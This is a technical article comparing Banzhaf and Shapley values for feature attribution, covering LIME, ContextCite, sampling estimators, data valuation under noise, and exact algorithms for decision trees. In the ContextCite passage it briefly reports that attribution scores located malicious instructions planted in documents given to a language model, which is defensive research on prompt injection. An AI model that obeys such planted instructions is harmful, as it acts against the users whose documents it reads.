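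By default, LIME departs from the second and third conditions. It uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, but with 1,000 samples and about 100 superpixels the penalty shrinks them by only about 1 percent. The sample weights matter more. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, an image with half of its superpixels has about half the weight of the complete image, and an empty image has almost none. With 100 superpixels, nearly all masks keep about half of them, and weighting raises the average number kept from 50 to about 51, so the coefficients should usually be close to Banzhaf values. With few features, the difference can be large. For the four credit features, the same weighting gives the clean record 1.45 points instead of 2.125, steady income 2.25, and the other two 1.00 each.

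Garreau and Mardaoui also tested a simple detector that returns 1 if all the pixels of a given shape are lit. They ran LIME on a handwritten digit with the default number of samples, and it gave each of the p superpixels that the shape crossed a coefficient of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. This is the Banzhaf value of a feature in a block of p features that must all be present.

To draw a mask, the text version of LIME first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size (*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, 2020). This produces nearly empty and nearly complete texts far more often than coin flips do. With equal weights, this way of masking would give the clean record 2.32 points and steady income 2.22, which reverses their order even though the model and the kind of fit are the same.

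The match with Banzhaf values also requires LIME to fit its model globally rather than locally. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an analysis of LIME for tabular data, LIME fits a simple model at a global scale when the bandwidth is very large. The linear fit that produces Banzhaf values likewise gives the coalition with no features as much weight as the actual input.

### Removing sentences from a language model's context

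A user who asks a language model about a set of documents may want to know which sentences led to a particular statement in the answer. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) measure this by keeping or removing each sentence with equal probability. The sentences, which they call sources, are the players. For each reduced context, they compute the probability that the model would give its original answer, without generating a new one. They then fit a linear model whose slopes are the sources' scores.

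Each mask keeps or drops each source by a fair coin flip, and all masks have equal weight, so the fit estimates the Banzhaf value of each source. The value function is the logit of the probability, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model suits an unbounded quantity better than one between 0 and 1. On this scale, an increase from 98 to 99 percent counts about as much as one from 50 to 67 percent. The scores are therefore average changes in the logit, not in the probability.

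Second, the fit uses the lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that sets many slopes to exactly zero. Because the masks are uncorrelated, with enough samples the penalty moves every slope toward zero by the same amount, and slopes smaller than that amount become zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the same procedure to individual tokens, sets the penalty to 0.01 in a standard software package. If masks are coded 0 and 1, each slope then approaches the Banzhaf value moved 0.04 toward zero as the number of samples grows.

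In practice the samples are few; in one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 reduced contexts for 98 sources. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer equations than unknowns, so the method relies on the lasso and on the assumption that only a few sources matter, which they found was often true. With only 32 runs of the model, ContextCite outperformed the baselines, including scores based on attention weights, on several data sets. One of their two measures, how well the summed scores rank the effects of random removals, favors any method that fits a linear model to random removals. The other, the drop in probability after removing the highest-scoring sources, doesn't have this bias. They also used the scores to look for malicious instructions planted in documents given to Llama-3-8B. The planted text received the highest score in 90 of the 91 cases where the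 attack had worked.

*AttriBoT* (2024), which presents faster ways to compute leave-one-out scores, describes ContextCite as an approximation of those scores. This is right if the sources contribute independently, since all the rules then agree, but wrong if the sources are redundant. For example, if two sentences state the same fact and either is enough to raise the logit by 4, both leave-one-out scores are 0, but both Banzhaf values are 2. A user who wants to know where the answer came from would probably prefer to see both sentences.

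### Estimating the values from a sample

Calculating Banzhaf values exactly for a general model requires all 2ⁿ values of v, which is impractical beyond about 20 or 30 features. Analysts therefore estimate Banzhaf values from a sample of coalitions. Decision trees are an exception because their structure allows a faster exact calculation.

Plain Monte Carlo repeats the coin-flip procedure separately for each feature. Each pair of evaluations contributes to only one feature's estimate, so 20n evaluations provide ten pairs for each of the n features.

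In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) proposed maximum sample reuse, which uses every evaluation for every feature. It estimates each Banzhaf value from a single batch of coalitions, as the mean output with the feature minus the mean output without it. These estimates pick up more noise from the other features than paired differences do. Wang and Jia's bound on the number of evaluations needed to bring the overall error (the square root of the sum of squared errors) below ε grows in proportion to n² log n / ε² for plain Monte Carlo and n log n / ε² for sample reuse. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, showed that this kind of reuse works for any weighted Banzhaf value with p between 0 and 1, although Wang and Jia had claimed that among semivalues only the Banzhaf value allows it. For the weighted values, the analyst includes each feature in a coalition independently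 with probability p.

Kernel Banzhaf, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead fits the line to a sample. It draws a random coalition S, adds its complement (all the features not in S), and repeats until the budget is spent. The fit then depends only on the difference between the two values in each pair. In the credit example, the coalition of A and B scores 3 and its complement of C and D scores 0, which gives the equation

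x_A + x_B − x_C − x_D = 3 − 0

The exact Banzhaf values give 2.25 on the left-hand side, so they don't satisfy this equation. They are the least-squares solution to the equations for all eight complementary pairs, and Kernel Banzhaf computes the least-squares solution for the pairs it has drawn.

Pairing also removes a large source of error, because subtracting the complement's value cancels the constant and, in the ±1/2 coding, the interactions between two features. If a model never combines more than two features at a time, n suitable pairs therefore recover the Banzhaf values exactly.

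Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on eight data sets with 8 to 241 features. They used tree models, for which they could calculate the exact values, and gave each method 20n evaluations in each of 50 runs. The table gives the median of the squared error divided by the sum of the squared Banzhaf values:

| Data set | Features | Plain Monte Carlo | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
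| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.0158 | 0.0511 | 0.0009 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |
| TUANDROMD | 241 | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

The square roots of these figures give the typical error relative to the overall size of the scores. On the largest data set, this is about 3 percent for Kernel Banzhaf, 12 percent for plain Monte Carlo and 24 percent for sample reuse. Kernel Banzhaf had the lowest median error on all eight data sets, and tests with small neural networks gave similar results. This advantage matters little for the smallest data set, where 20n is 160 evaluations and an exact calculation takes only 256.

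Sample reuse did worse than plain Monte Carlo here, although Wang and Jia found the opposite on a set of ten training examples, with the accuracy of the trained model as v. Which method does better depends on how much v varies between coalitions compared with how much a single player changes it, and the bounds ignore this difference.

The error guarantee for Kernel Banzhaf depends on how well the line fits v without its constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the estimated Banzhaf values is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Banzhaf values, provided the number of evaluations is on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(δε). The factor γ is the sum of squared errors of the line without its constant, divided by the sum of that line's squared values. It is 0 if v is exactly linear and has no constant, and about 3.2 in the credit example.

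Liu and colleagues found a median γ of around 100, which they call small. With γ = 100, guaranteeing a relative squared error of 0.001 requires an ε of 0.00001, and therefore on the order of 100,000n evaluations or more. The experiments reached that accuracy with 20n. The guarantee requires so many more evaluations partly because γ includes the constant term. Adding 100 points to every credit score would raise γ to over 3,000 without changing the paired estimates.

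Regression estimates are also biased, meaning their average over many runs need not equal the exact value. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* combines regression with Monte Carlo sampling. Its method fits a model to sampled values of v, computes that model's scores exactly, and uses Monte Carlo sampling to correct for the difference between the model and v. The method also applies to Banzhaf values, but the reported errors are for Shapley values only. With a tree ensemble as the fitted model and a large sample, these errors were sometimes several orders of magnitude below those of a leading regression method. The improvement depends on how well the trees approximate v.

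### Rankings when the evaluations are noisy

Wang and Jia study a case in which v(S) is random, rather than fixed as it has been so far. Their players are training examples, and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. Neural network training involves random choices, so training twice on the same examples gives different accuracies. They valued 20 CIFAR10 images five times and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

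To explain this, they define a safety margin. Take two players i and j, and suppose that i adds more than j by at least τ, on average, to coalitions of every size. The safety margin is the smallest total change to the values of v that can reverse their ranking. They measure the change as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all coalitions. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue:

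| Number of players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | τ | 1.9τ | 2τ |
| 20 | τ | 13τ | 512τ |

Noise does the most damage where the weights are largest. The Shapley value puts large weights on a few very small and very large coalitions, so errors in the values of those coalitions can change the ranking. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so no small group of them has this much influence. The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of players, but so does the number of values that can be wrong. If every value is off by the same amount, the margin allows an error of τ/2 per value, regardless of the number of players.

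The theorem's guarantee applies only when feature i is ahead of feature j at every coalition size. Every semivalue then ranks i above j, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values already agree on these pairs. The guarantee doesn't cover A and B in the credit example, where the clean record is ahead by 3 points when both other features are absent, steady income is ahead by 2 when one is present, and they tie when both are present. The theorem also considers the worst possible noise, which Wang and Jia acknowledge as a limitation.

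Li and Yu replied that the best choice depends on the noise. In their model, the noise in v(S) is a product of one random factor per player, and the factor's variance is σ₁₁ if the player is absent and σ₂₂ if the player is present. The covariance between the two factors is σ₁₂, and they assume it is smaller than both variances. They look for the semivalue whose scores are the least uncertain in the worst case, and prove that it is the weighted Banzhaf value with

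p = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂)

If the two variances are equal, p is 1/2 and the ordinary Banzhaf value is best. If σ₁₁ is 1.5, σ₂₂ is 0.5 and σ₁₂ is 0, small coalitions are noisier than large ones. The formula then gives p = 0.75, which puts more weight on large coalitions.

Li and Yu then compared rankings over ten random seeds on 20 data sets, trying 21 values of p. The ordinary Banzhaf value gave the most consistent ranking on only one data set, and the best p ranged from 0 to 0.85. It still had a higher rank correlation than the Shapley value on all 20, for example 0.839 against 0.256 on the 2dplanes data set. Li and Yu chose the best p after seeing the results, which favors the weighted values. They also used a different sampling method to estimate Shapley values, so some of the inconsistency may come from sampling instead of training.

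A consistent ranking can still be a poor one. Li and Yu mislabeled 20 percent of the training examples and tested how well low scores identified them. On 13 of the 20 data sets, p = 0.05 worked best. On 2dplanes, p = 0.8 gave the most consistent ranking, but p = 0.05 worked best for identifying the mislabeled examples, and the Shapley value worked better than the Banzhaf value.

Robustness can also mean that scores stay stable when someone adds worthless data. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that labels a point by a vote of its five nearest training examples. The researchers added randomly labeled examples far from the test points. The new examples had Banzhaf values of zero and left the Banzhaf values of the original examples unchanged, but the total Shapley value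 of the original examples fell by over 25 percent. A distant example can affect the vote only if few closer ones are present, and the Shapley value gives such small coalitions far more weight than the Banzhaf value does.

Whether noise is a reason to prefer Banzhaf values for feature attribution depends on how the analyst computes v. If the baseline is fixed and the model is deterministic, v has no noise. Liu and colleagues added random noise to v in a feature attribution test, but they compared ways of estimating Banzhaf values, not Banzhaf values with Shapley values. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate method at low noise levels and about as accurate as sample reuse at high ones.

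Estimating the marginal average from a sample of rows introduces noise. The full coalition's value has no sampling error, because v(N) is the prediction itself, but the values of small coalitions depend heavily on which rows the analyst drew. This resembles the case in which Li and Yu's formula favors a p above 1/2. Averaging over more rows reduces the noise without changing what the scores measure, whereas changing p replaces the Banzhaf value with a different quantity.

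## Exact computation for decision trees

An analyst can compute Banzhaf values exactly, without sampling coalitions, if the model is a decision tree or an ensemble of trees. Zhu and colleagues show that v(S) for a tree is a sum over the leaves, where each leaf contributes its value multiplied by the probability of reaching it when only the features in S are present. Banzhaf and Shapley values are linear, so the analyst can score each leaf separately and add up the results. Each leaf's score has a short formula because the probability of reaching the leaf is a product with one factor for each feature tested on the path to it.

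### The credit model as a tree

The credit model from the first section is equivalent to a tree that tests steady income (B) first. If the applicant has it, the tree tests savings (C), a long stay (D) and a clean record (A), and stops as soon as the score is certain. Otherwise it tests A, C and D in that order. The baseline applicant has none of the four features, so every coalition leads to exactly one leaf.

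One leaf gives 3 points to applicants who have A but neither B nor C. Adding A brings an applicant to this leaf only if the coin flips leave out both B and C, which happens a quarter of the time. The leaf therefore adds 3/4 of a point to A's Banzhaf value. Nadel and Wettenstein (2026), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the general formulas. For a leaf with value w whose path depends on k features, m of which must be present and the rest absent, the contributions are:

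| | Feature that must be present | Feature that must be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | w / 2ᵏ⁻¹ | −w / 2ᵏ⁻¹ |
| Shapley | w · (m − 1)! (k − m)! / k! | −w · m! (k − m − 1)! / k! |

Two of the tree's eight leaves have a score of 0 and contribute nothing. The other six give A the following amounts:

| Leaf | Score | Contribution to A's Banzhaf value | Contribution to A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
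| B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, no C, D | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, no C, no D, A | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| No B, A, no C | 3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| No B, A, C, D | 5 | 5/8 | 5/12 |
| No B, A, C, no D | 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Sum | | 17/8 | 23/12 |

The sums match the values calculated from all 16 coalitions. Processing eight leaves instead of 16 coalitions saves little work here, but the number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature, while the number of leaves depends only on the size of the tree.

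### A single running number

With the path-dependent average, a leaf's probability can also be a fraction, because each test on an absent feature leads to both branches, weighted by their shares of the training rows. The probability of reaching a leaf is

share of the training rows in the leaf × Π qⱼ (for j in S)

The factor qⱼ is 0 if the input fails any of the path's tests on feature j. If it passes them all, qⱼ is 1 divided by the product of the row shares at those tests. A feature that the path never tests has a factor of 1, so adding it makes no difference to this leaf.

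In the fever-and-cough tree from the first section, half of the rows pass each of the two tests on the way to the leaf with a risk of 80. For a patient with both symptoms, both factors are therefore 2, and the probability of reaching the leaf is 1/4 if neither feature is present, 1/2 if one is, and 1 if both are.

A Banzhaf value requires the average of this probability over all coalitions. Each feature on the path contributes a factor of 1 in the half of coalitions where it is absent and qⱼ in the half where it is present. Features are included independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, each equal to (1 + qⱼ)/2. Karczmarz and colleagues therefore keep a single running product, starting at 1, as they move down the tree. At each branch they multiply it by the branch's share of the rows and by (1 + q)/2 for the feature tested. If the path has already tested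 that feature, they first divide out its old factor.

At a leaf, they obtain feature i's contribution by dividing out its factor, (1 + qᵢ)/2, and multiplying by qᵢ − 1 and the leaf's value. For the patient with fever and cough, the calculation goes as follows:

1. On the fever branch, the running number becomes 1 × 1/2 × (1 + 2)/2 = 3/4.
2. On the cough branch, it becomes 3/4 × 1/2 × (1 + 2)/2 = 9/16. This is the average of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1.
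3. To score fever, we divide by its factor of 3/2, which leaves 3/8.
4. Fever's Banzhaf value is 3/8 × (2 − 1) × 80 = 30.

Cough also scores 30. The other three leaves contribute nothing because their risk is 0. For a patient with fever but no cough, q is 0 for cough, and the running number at the same leaf is 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16. Fever then scores 10 and cough scores −30, because learning that the patient has no cough lowers the expected risk.

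### One number for each coalition size

The same walk works for Shapley values, but a single number is no longer enough, because the Shapley weight of a coalition depends on its size. Karczmarz and colleagues therefore keep a list with one entry for each size from 0 up to the number of features on the path so far. Each entry is the average probability over coalitions of that size, divided by the length of the list. When a feature with factor q joins a list for g features, the new entry for size k is

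[(g + 1 − k) · old entry for k + k · q · old entry for k − 1] / (g + 2)

The two calculations for the leaf with a risk of 80 compare as follows:

| Step | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | 1 |
| After the fever branch | 3/4 | 1/4, 1/2 |
| After the cough branch | 9/16 | 1/12, 1/6, 1/3 |
| Fever removed again | 3/8 | 1/8, 1/4 |

The last Shapley list adds up to 3/8, so fever again scores 30. The Shapley and Banzhaf values always match when a path tests only two features, but they differ with a third. Suppose the tree also tests for recent travel below the cough branch, and a quarter of the rows there pass. Suppose also that the leaf for patients who pass all three tests keeps its value of 80. This leaf then holds 1/16 of the rows, and the factor for travel is 4. For a patient who passes all three tests, the leaf contributes 80 × 1/16 × 3/2 × 5/2 = 18.75 to fever's Banzhaf value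 and 20 to its Shapley value.

### Bounds and measured times

A running time of O(TL) grows at most in proportion to T times L, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in a tree. D is the maximum tree depth, and n is the number of features.

TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for Shapley values, removes each feature on a leaf's path in turn. A path has up to D features and each removal takes up to D steps, so the total is O(TLD² + n). The same procedure can compute Banzhaf values by keeping a single number where TreeSHAP keeps a list. Each removal then takes one step, which reduces the total to O(TLD + n).

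Karczmarz and colleagues then made both calculations faster by combining leaves. All leaves below a branch share a factor for the feature tested there, unless the tree tests that feature again further down. Their algorithm first adds up the results of these leaves, then removes the feature once from the total. For Shapley values, this requires lists of equal length, so the algorithm pads the shorter ones with dummy features whose factor is 1.

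| Value | Scoring each leaf separately | Combining leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | O(TLD² + n) | O(TLD + n) |
| Banzhaf | O(TLD + n) | O(TL + n) |

No algorithm can improve on O(TL + n) in general, since reading the trees takes up to TL steps and writing the scores takes n. The abstract of the conference version, *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (Karczmarz, Michalak and colleagues, 2022), compares this bound with O(TLD² + n) for Shapley values. The actual difference was smaller, because the 2021 paper had already reduced the Shapley bound to O(TLD + n).

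In 2021 they timed their Banzhaf program against three Shapley programs, using one processor thread. The table shows the fastest of the three in each case:

| Model | Depth limit | Banzhaf | Fastest Shapley program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, one tree | 10 | 0.41 s | 0.41 s | 1 |
| NHANES health survey, one tree | 40 | 3.6 s | 35 s | 10 |
| Health insurance, one tree | 60 | 4 min 55 s | 23 min 18 s | 5 |
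| Flight delays, one tree | 100 | 14 min 28 s | 5 h 9 min | 21 |
| Flight delays, 250 boosted trees | 10 | 13 min 18 s | 48 min 8 s | 4 |

The other two Shapley programs took 5 hours 23 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes on the deep flights tree. The Banzhaf program's advantage was largest on this tree, but much smaller than one might expect from the tree's depth limit of 100. Running-time bounds don't account for how long each step takes, and many leaves are much shallower than the maximum depth.

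The new Shapley algorithm performed worse in practice than its bound suggests. It was slower than the researchers' own version of the original algorithm on three of the four boosted ensembles, and slower than the standard TreeSHAP program on the deep flights tree. However, it was clearly faster than their version of the original on artificial trees of increasing depth.

### Rounding errors in deep trees

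To measure rounding errors, Karczmarz and colleagues built an artificial tree whose correct scores they knew. Its first test leads to one of two branches of identical shape, one with the value 0 at every leaf and the other with the value 777. The tests further down never change the output, so only the feature tested at the top should have a nonzero score. Each of these lower tests splits off a single leaf, which makes the tree very deep without making it large.

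The error of the Shapley programs grew exponentially with tree depth and reached about 1 near depth 50, where the researchers judged the implementation unusable. The Banzhaf program's errors remained negligible. On the health insurance tree, two Shapley programs gave very different scores for the same customer, a difference the researchers also attributed to rounding.

The removal step explains much of the difference. For a Banzhaf value, removing a feature means dividing by (1 + q)/2, which is never less than 1/2, so the division cannot greatly enlarge an error. For a Shapley value, the algorithm has to solve for the old list one entry at a time:

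old entry for k = [(g + 2) · new entry for k − k · q · old entry for k − 1] / (g + 1 − k)

Each entry depends on the one before it, so errors carry over. If q is at least 1, they grow at every step in the second half of the list. If q is 1 and the path has 50 features, an error halfway along the list grows by a factor of about 6 × 10¹³ by the last entry. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so the last entry has about two correct digits.

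Karczmarz and colleagues also report that, on boosted trees of depth only 4 for the NHANES data, different Shapley programs put the ten most important features in different orders. Rounding in the removal step probably isn't the cause here, since with four features it enlarges an error by a factor of about three at most. Features with almost equal scores can switch places for other reasons, such as a program storing some numbers with fewer digits.

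### Shapley values from weighted Banzhaf values

These experiments showed that particular Shapley programs were inaccurate, but not that the Shapley value itself is hard to compute accurately. Li and colleagues examined this question in 2026 by testing Linear TreeShap, an O(LD) algorithm from 2022 that stores each path as a polynomial, and the faster Shapley algorithm of Karczmarz and colleagues. Both repeatedly solve equations that magnify small errors. For trees of depth 20, these errors can grow by a factor of more than 100,000, and the factor increases exponentially with depth. The public program for Linear TreeShap partly avoids the problem by handling shorter polynomials separately, but this takes more time.

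Their alternative, TreeGrad-Shap, uses the fact that the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all inclusion probabilities p from 0 to 1. For a given p, the running number needs only one change, which is to multiply by 1 − p + pq instead of (1 + q)/2. In the leaf with three tests, the contribution to fever's weighted Banzhaf value is

5 · (1 + p) · (1 + 3p)

At p = 1/2, this is the 18.75 points calculated earlier, and its average over all p is 20, the Shapley contribution.

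Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule, computes this average exactly from the polynomial's values at a few well-chosen points. For the polynomial above, the two points from the credit example are enough. It equals about 9.90 at p ≈ 0.211 and 30.10 at p ≈ 0.789, and the mean of these values is 20. For a tree of depth D, D/2 points (rounded up) are enough, so TreeGrad-Shap takes O(LD) time per tree. With only one point, the rule evaluates the polynomial at p = 1/2, which gives the Banzhaf value.

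This method is accurate because it never has to reverse the steps that built a long list. The quadrature points lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the factors 1 − p + pq are positive at each of them, and the averaging weights are positive too. Only p = 1, the leave-one-out score, needs special treatment, because the factor is then 0 if the input fails a test.

Li and colleagues tested accuracy on trees with only 11 features, so that they could calculate the correct Shapley values from all 2,048 coalitions. The trees were up to about 64 levels deep. The error of Linear TreeShap was up to 10¹⁵ times larger than that of TreeGrad-Shap. Linear TreeShap is a weak baseline, but TreeGrad-Shap was also the most accurate method in a wider comparison that included the standard TreeSHAP program. Replacing the unstable equations with more stable ones did not fully solve the problem, as the error of a method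 that did so still rose from about 10⁻⁸ with 35 points to about 10 with 65.

### Eight points for any depth

In May 2026, Wettenstein and colleagues published Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which performs the same calculation for single features but always uses eight points. The time per prediction then depends on depth only through the size of the trees, and is O(TL) for Shapley values as well.

Eight points give an exact result if no path tests more than 16 different features, and an approximation otherwise. In the hardest test, trees for classifying images of clothing were up to 52 levels deep and tested up to 48 different features on one path. An exact result for 48 features requires 24 points, but using more than eight brought no practical improvement. Standard TreeSHAP became unstable beyond depth 32 on the same data.

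The error was measured by checking whether the scores add up to the correct total, which can miss errors that cancel between features. This is less of a concern because, on nine ensembles including the deep clothing model, the scores differed by at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹ from those of TreeGrad-Shap with enough points for an exact result. But eight points are not accurate enough for every possible tree. If a path tests 48 different features and the input fails every test, using eight points underestimates the contributions of the leaf at the end of the path by about 2 percent.

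On a standard processor, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP across all 12 benchmark ensembles, with a median of 3.84. For the deep clothing model, it explained 1,000 predictions in 0.8 seconds, compared with 8.3 for TreeSHAP. The researchers added their code to XGBoost, a widely used program for tree ensembles, for the release after version 3.2.0. The popular SHAP package uses XGBoost's own code for these models, so its users benefit without doing anything.

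### What remains of the advantage

Banzhaf values have lost almost all of the accuracy advantage they had over Shapley values in 2021. Wettenstein and colleagues point out that their method calculates Shapley values with the numerical stability of Banzhaf values, because it only averages weighted Banzhaf values. Accuracy is still a reason to prefer Banzhaf values if an analyst has very deep trees and only an older Shapley program. Rounding was never a serious problem for trees about six levels deep, like the smallest models in the 2026 benchmarks.

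Banzhaf values keep some of their speed advantage over Shapley values, because a Banzhaf value needs one running number per path and Quadrature-TreeSHAP needs eight. The Shapley calculation therefore takes up to about eight times as much arithmetic, however deep the tree is. The difference in time may be smaller, because Quadrature-TreeSHAP processes four points at once on a standard processor. Wettenstein and colleagues did not time a Banzhaf program, so this comparison is an estimate based on the number of operations.

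For the marginal average, Banzhaf values had no comparable advantage even in 2021. An existing algorithm computed Shapley values in O(TRL + n) time for a sample of R rows of data, and Karczmarz and colleagues note that a small change makes it compute Banzhaf values within the same bound. The newer method of Nadel and Wettenstein groups the rows by which tests they pass on each path and handles each group only once. It then applies one of the two leaf formulas from the credit example, which take almost the same amount of work. With 5 million rows of background data, it calculated Shapley values for 3 million predictions in 162 seconds on a standard processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. But its preparation time grows exponentially with depth, so it is impractical for very deep trees.

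Explaining a few thousand predictions from ordinary boosted trees therefore takes seconds or minutes with either Banzhaf or Shapley values. The speed of Banzhaf values still matters if an analyst has to explain many millions of predictions with the path-dependent average, or recalculate the values each time she removes a feature.

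## How often the two values rank features differently

Many users of attribution look only at the order of the features, so the choice between Banzhaf and Shapley values matters to them only if the two produce different orders. Karczmarz and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the orders are always the same for tree ensembles. Voting theorists had proved this for certain classes of voting rules, but a model need not have the regularities of a voting rule. The credit example refutes the hypothesis as a general law, since the credit model is a decision tree and the two values rank clean record (A) and steady income (B) in opposite orders. The remaining questions are how often such reversals happen and why.

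### Comparing two features at a time

To compare feature i with feature j, take a coalition S that contains neither. Feature i can join S alone or join it after j, and the same is true of j with the roles reversed. When we subtract j's score from i's, the terms v(S) and v(S ∪ {i, j}) cancel, which leaves

σᵢ − σⱼ = Σ (wₛ + wₛ₊₁) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

Here wₛ is the rule's weight for a coalition of size s, and the sum runs over all coalitions without i and j. The expression in brackets is i's lead over j when S is the company they join. The combined weights for small models are as follows:

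| Features in total | Size of S | Number of such S | Shapley weight of each | Banzhaf weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

With two or three features, the combined weights match, so the gap between any two features is the same under both rules. Each feature's Banzhaf value is therefore its Shapley value plus the same constant, and both rules rank the features in the same order from highest to lowest. Rankings by absolute size can still differ, because the constant can change which value is farther from zero. If two features have Shapley values of −0.2 and 0.1 and the constant is 0.25, their Banzhaf values are 0.05 and 0.35, so the feature with the larger absolute Shapley value has the smaller absolute Banzhaf value.

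With four or more features, Banzhaf and Shapley values can rank two features in opposite orders, but only if one feature contributes more on average at some coalition sizes and the other contributes more at others. If feature i contributes at least as much on average as feature j at every size, any non-negative weighting of the sizes gives i a value at least as high as j's. In a weighted vote, a member with more votes always contributes at least as much as one with fewer, so the two values can never rank members in opposite orders.

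### The reversal in the credit example

For A and B, the lead changes hands:

| S | v(S with A) | v(S with B) | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| D | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| CD | 5 | 5 | 0 |

On its own, a clean record (A) is worth 3 points and a steady income (B) is worth none. If the applicant also has exactly one of savings (C) and a long stay (D), the income brings her total to 5 points, while the record brings it to only 3. The Shapley weights give A a lead of 3/3 − 2/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. The Banzhaf weights give more weight to the two middle rows, which puts B ahead by 1/4. With inclusion probability p, A's lead is 3(1 − p)² − 4p(1 − p) = (1 − p)(3 − 7p), so the order flips at p = 3/7.

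The same arithmetic works for any four-feature model. Let E be i's total lead over j in the first and last rows, and let M be j's total lead over i in the two middle rows. The Shapley value ranks i above j if 2E is greater than M, and the Banzhaf value does so if E is greater than M. The two rankings therefore differ when M is between E and 2E, as in this example, where E is 3 and M is 4.

If the 16 outputs of a four-feature model were independent draws from a normal distribution, the two values would rank about 10 percent of feature pairs in opposite orders. The figure would be 38 percent with ten features and 49 percent with twenty, close to the 50 percent expected of unrelated rankings. Any agreement in practice has to come from the structure of real models, whose outputs are not independent random numbers.

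### Average importance on uniform binary data

Karczmarz and colleagues prove that, in one case, the structure of the model and data makes the two values agree. Their result concerns a feature's average absolute importance, which is the absolute value of its score averaged over all rows of a data set. Analysts often use this average to rank features for a model as a whole.

The theorem assumes that all features are yes/no, that every combination of them is equally common in the data, and that v is the marginal average. The model must also be monotone, meaning that switching a given feature on never raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others. The average absolute importance of feature i is then

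½ × the average of |f(x) − f(x with feature i flipped)|

for any non-negative weights that add up to 1, and therefore for both Shapley and Banzhaf values. The proof has three steps:

1. When i joins S, the change in v is half the average of f(x′) − f(x′ with i flipped), taken over all inputs x′ that agree with x on i and on the features in S.
2. Because the model is monotone, all these differences have the same sign for a given x. Nothing cancels, so the size of the weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the sizes.
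3. Averaged over every x in the data, each x′ counts equally often, whatever S is. Every coalition therefore contributes the same amount, and the weights drop out because they add up to 1.

If we apply this to all 16 possible credit applicants, the average importance is 1.06 for a clean record, 1.19 for a steady income and 0.56 for each of the other two features. These are half the Banzhaf values from the first section, and averaging Shapley values gives the same results. The two values still differ for single predictions. For the applicant with all four features, the clean record has a Banzhaf value of 0.586 and a Shapley value of 0.568.

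The proof works for independent yes/no features even if they are not equally common. Suppose each credit feature is present in a share r of applicants, independently of the others. Under every rule, A's lead in average importance is then 2r(1 − r)²(3 − 7r), which is positive when r is below 3/7. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to the data instead of the choice of weights.

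The result can fail when features are correlated. Suppose half of the applicants have all four features and the other half have none. The clean record then has a higher average Shapley value than the steady income (0.96 to 0.79) but a lower average Banzhaf value (1.06 to 1.19). Real data sets nearly always contain correlated features, and most also contain features with more than two values, such as age. One-hot columns are an extreme case of correlation, since a flight has exactly one carrier and most combinations of the carrier columns never occur. Trained trees are also rarely monotone. The theorem shows why the two averages might rank features the same way on some data sets, but it doesn't guarantee this for any of the four that Karczmarz and colleagues tested.

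### Counting swaps on real models

The four data sets were Boston house prices (506 rows and 13 columns), the NHANES health survey (8,023 rows and 79 columns), health insurance customers (304,887 rows and 14 columns) and flight delays (about 1.5 million rows and 647 columns, most of them one-hot encoded). On each, the researchers trained an ensemble of 100 or 250 boosted trees of limited depth, and a single tree that could grow much deeper, except on the Boston data.

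For each prediction, they ranked the features by Shapley and by Banzhaf value and counted the swaps needed to turn one list into the other. A swap can exchange any two features, not just neighbors. If a feature was in the top ten of only one list, they added it to the end of the other. The table gives the average number of swaps:

| Model | Depth limit | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
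| NHANES, boosted | 4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Health insurance, boosted | 4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | – |
| Boston, boosted | 6 | 0.02 | 1.05 | – |
| Flights, boosted | 10 | 0.23 | 3.08 | 8.63 |
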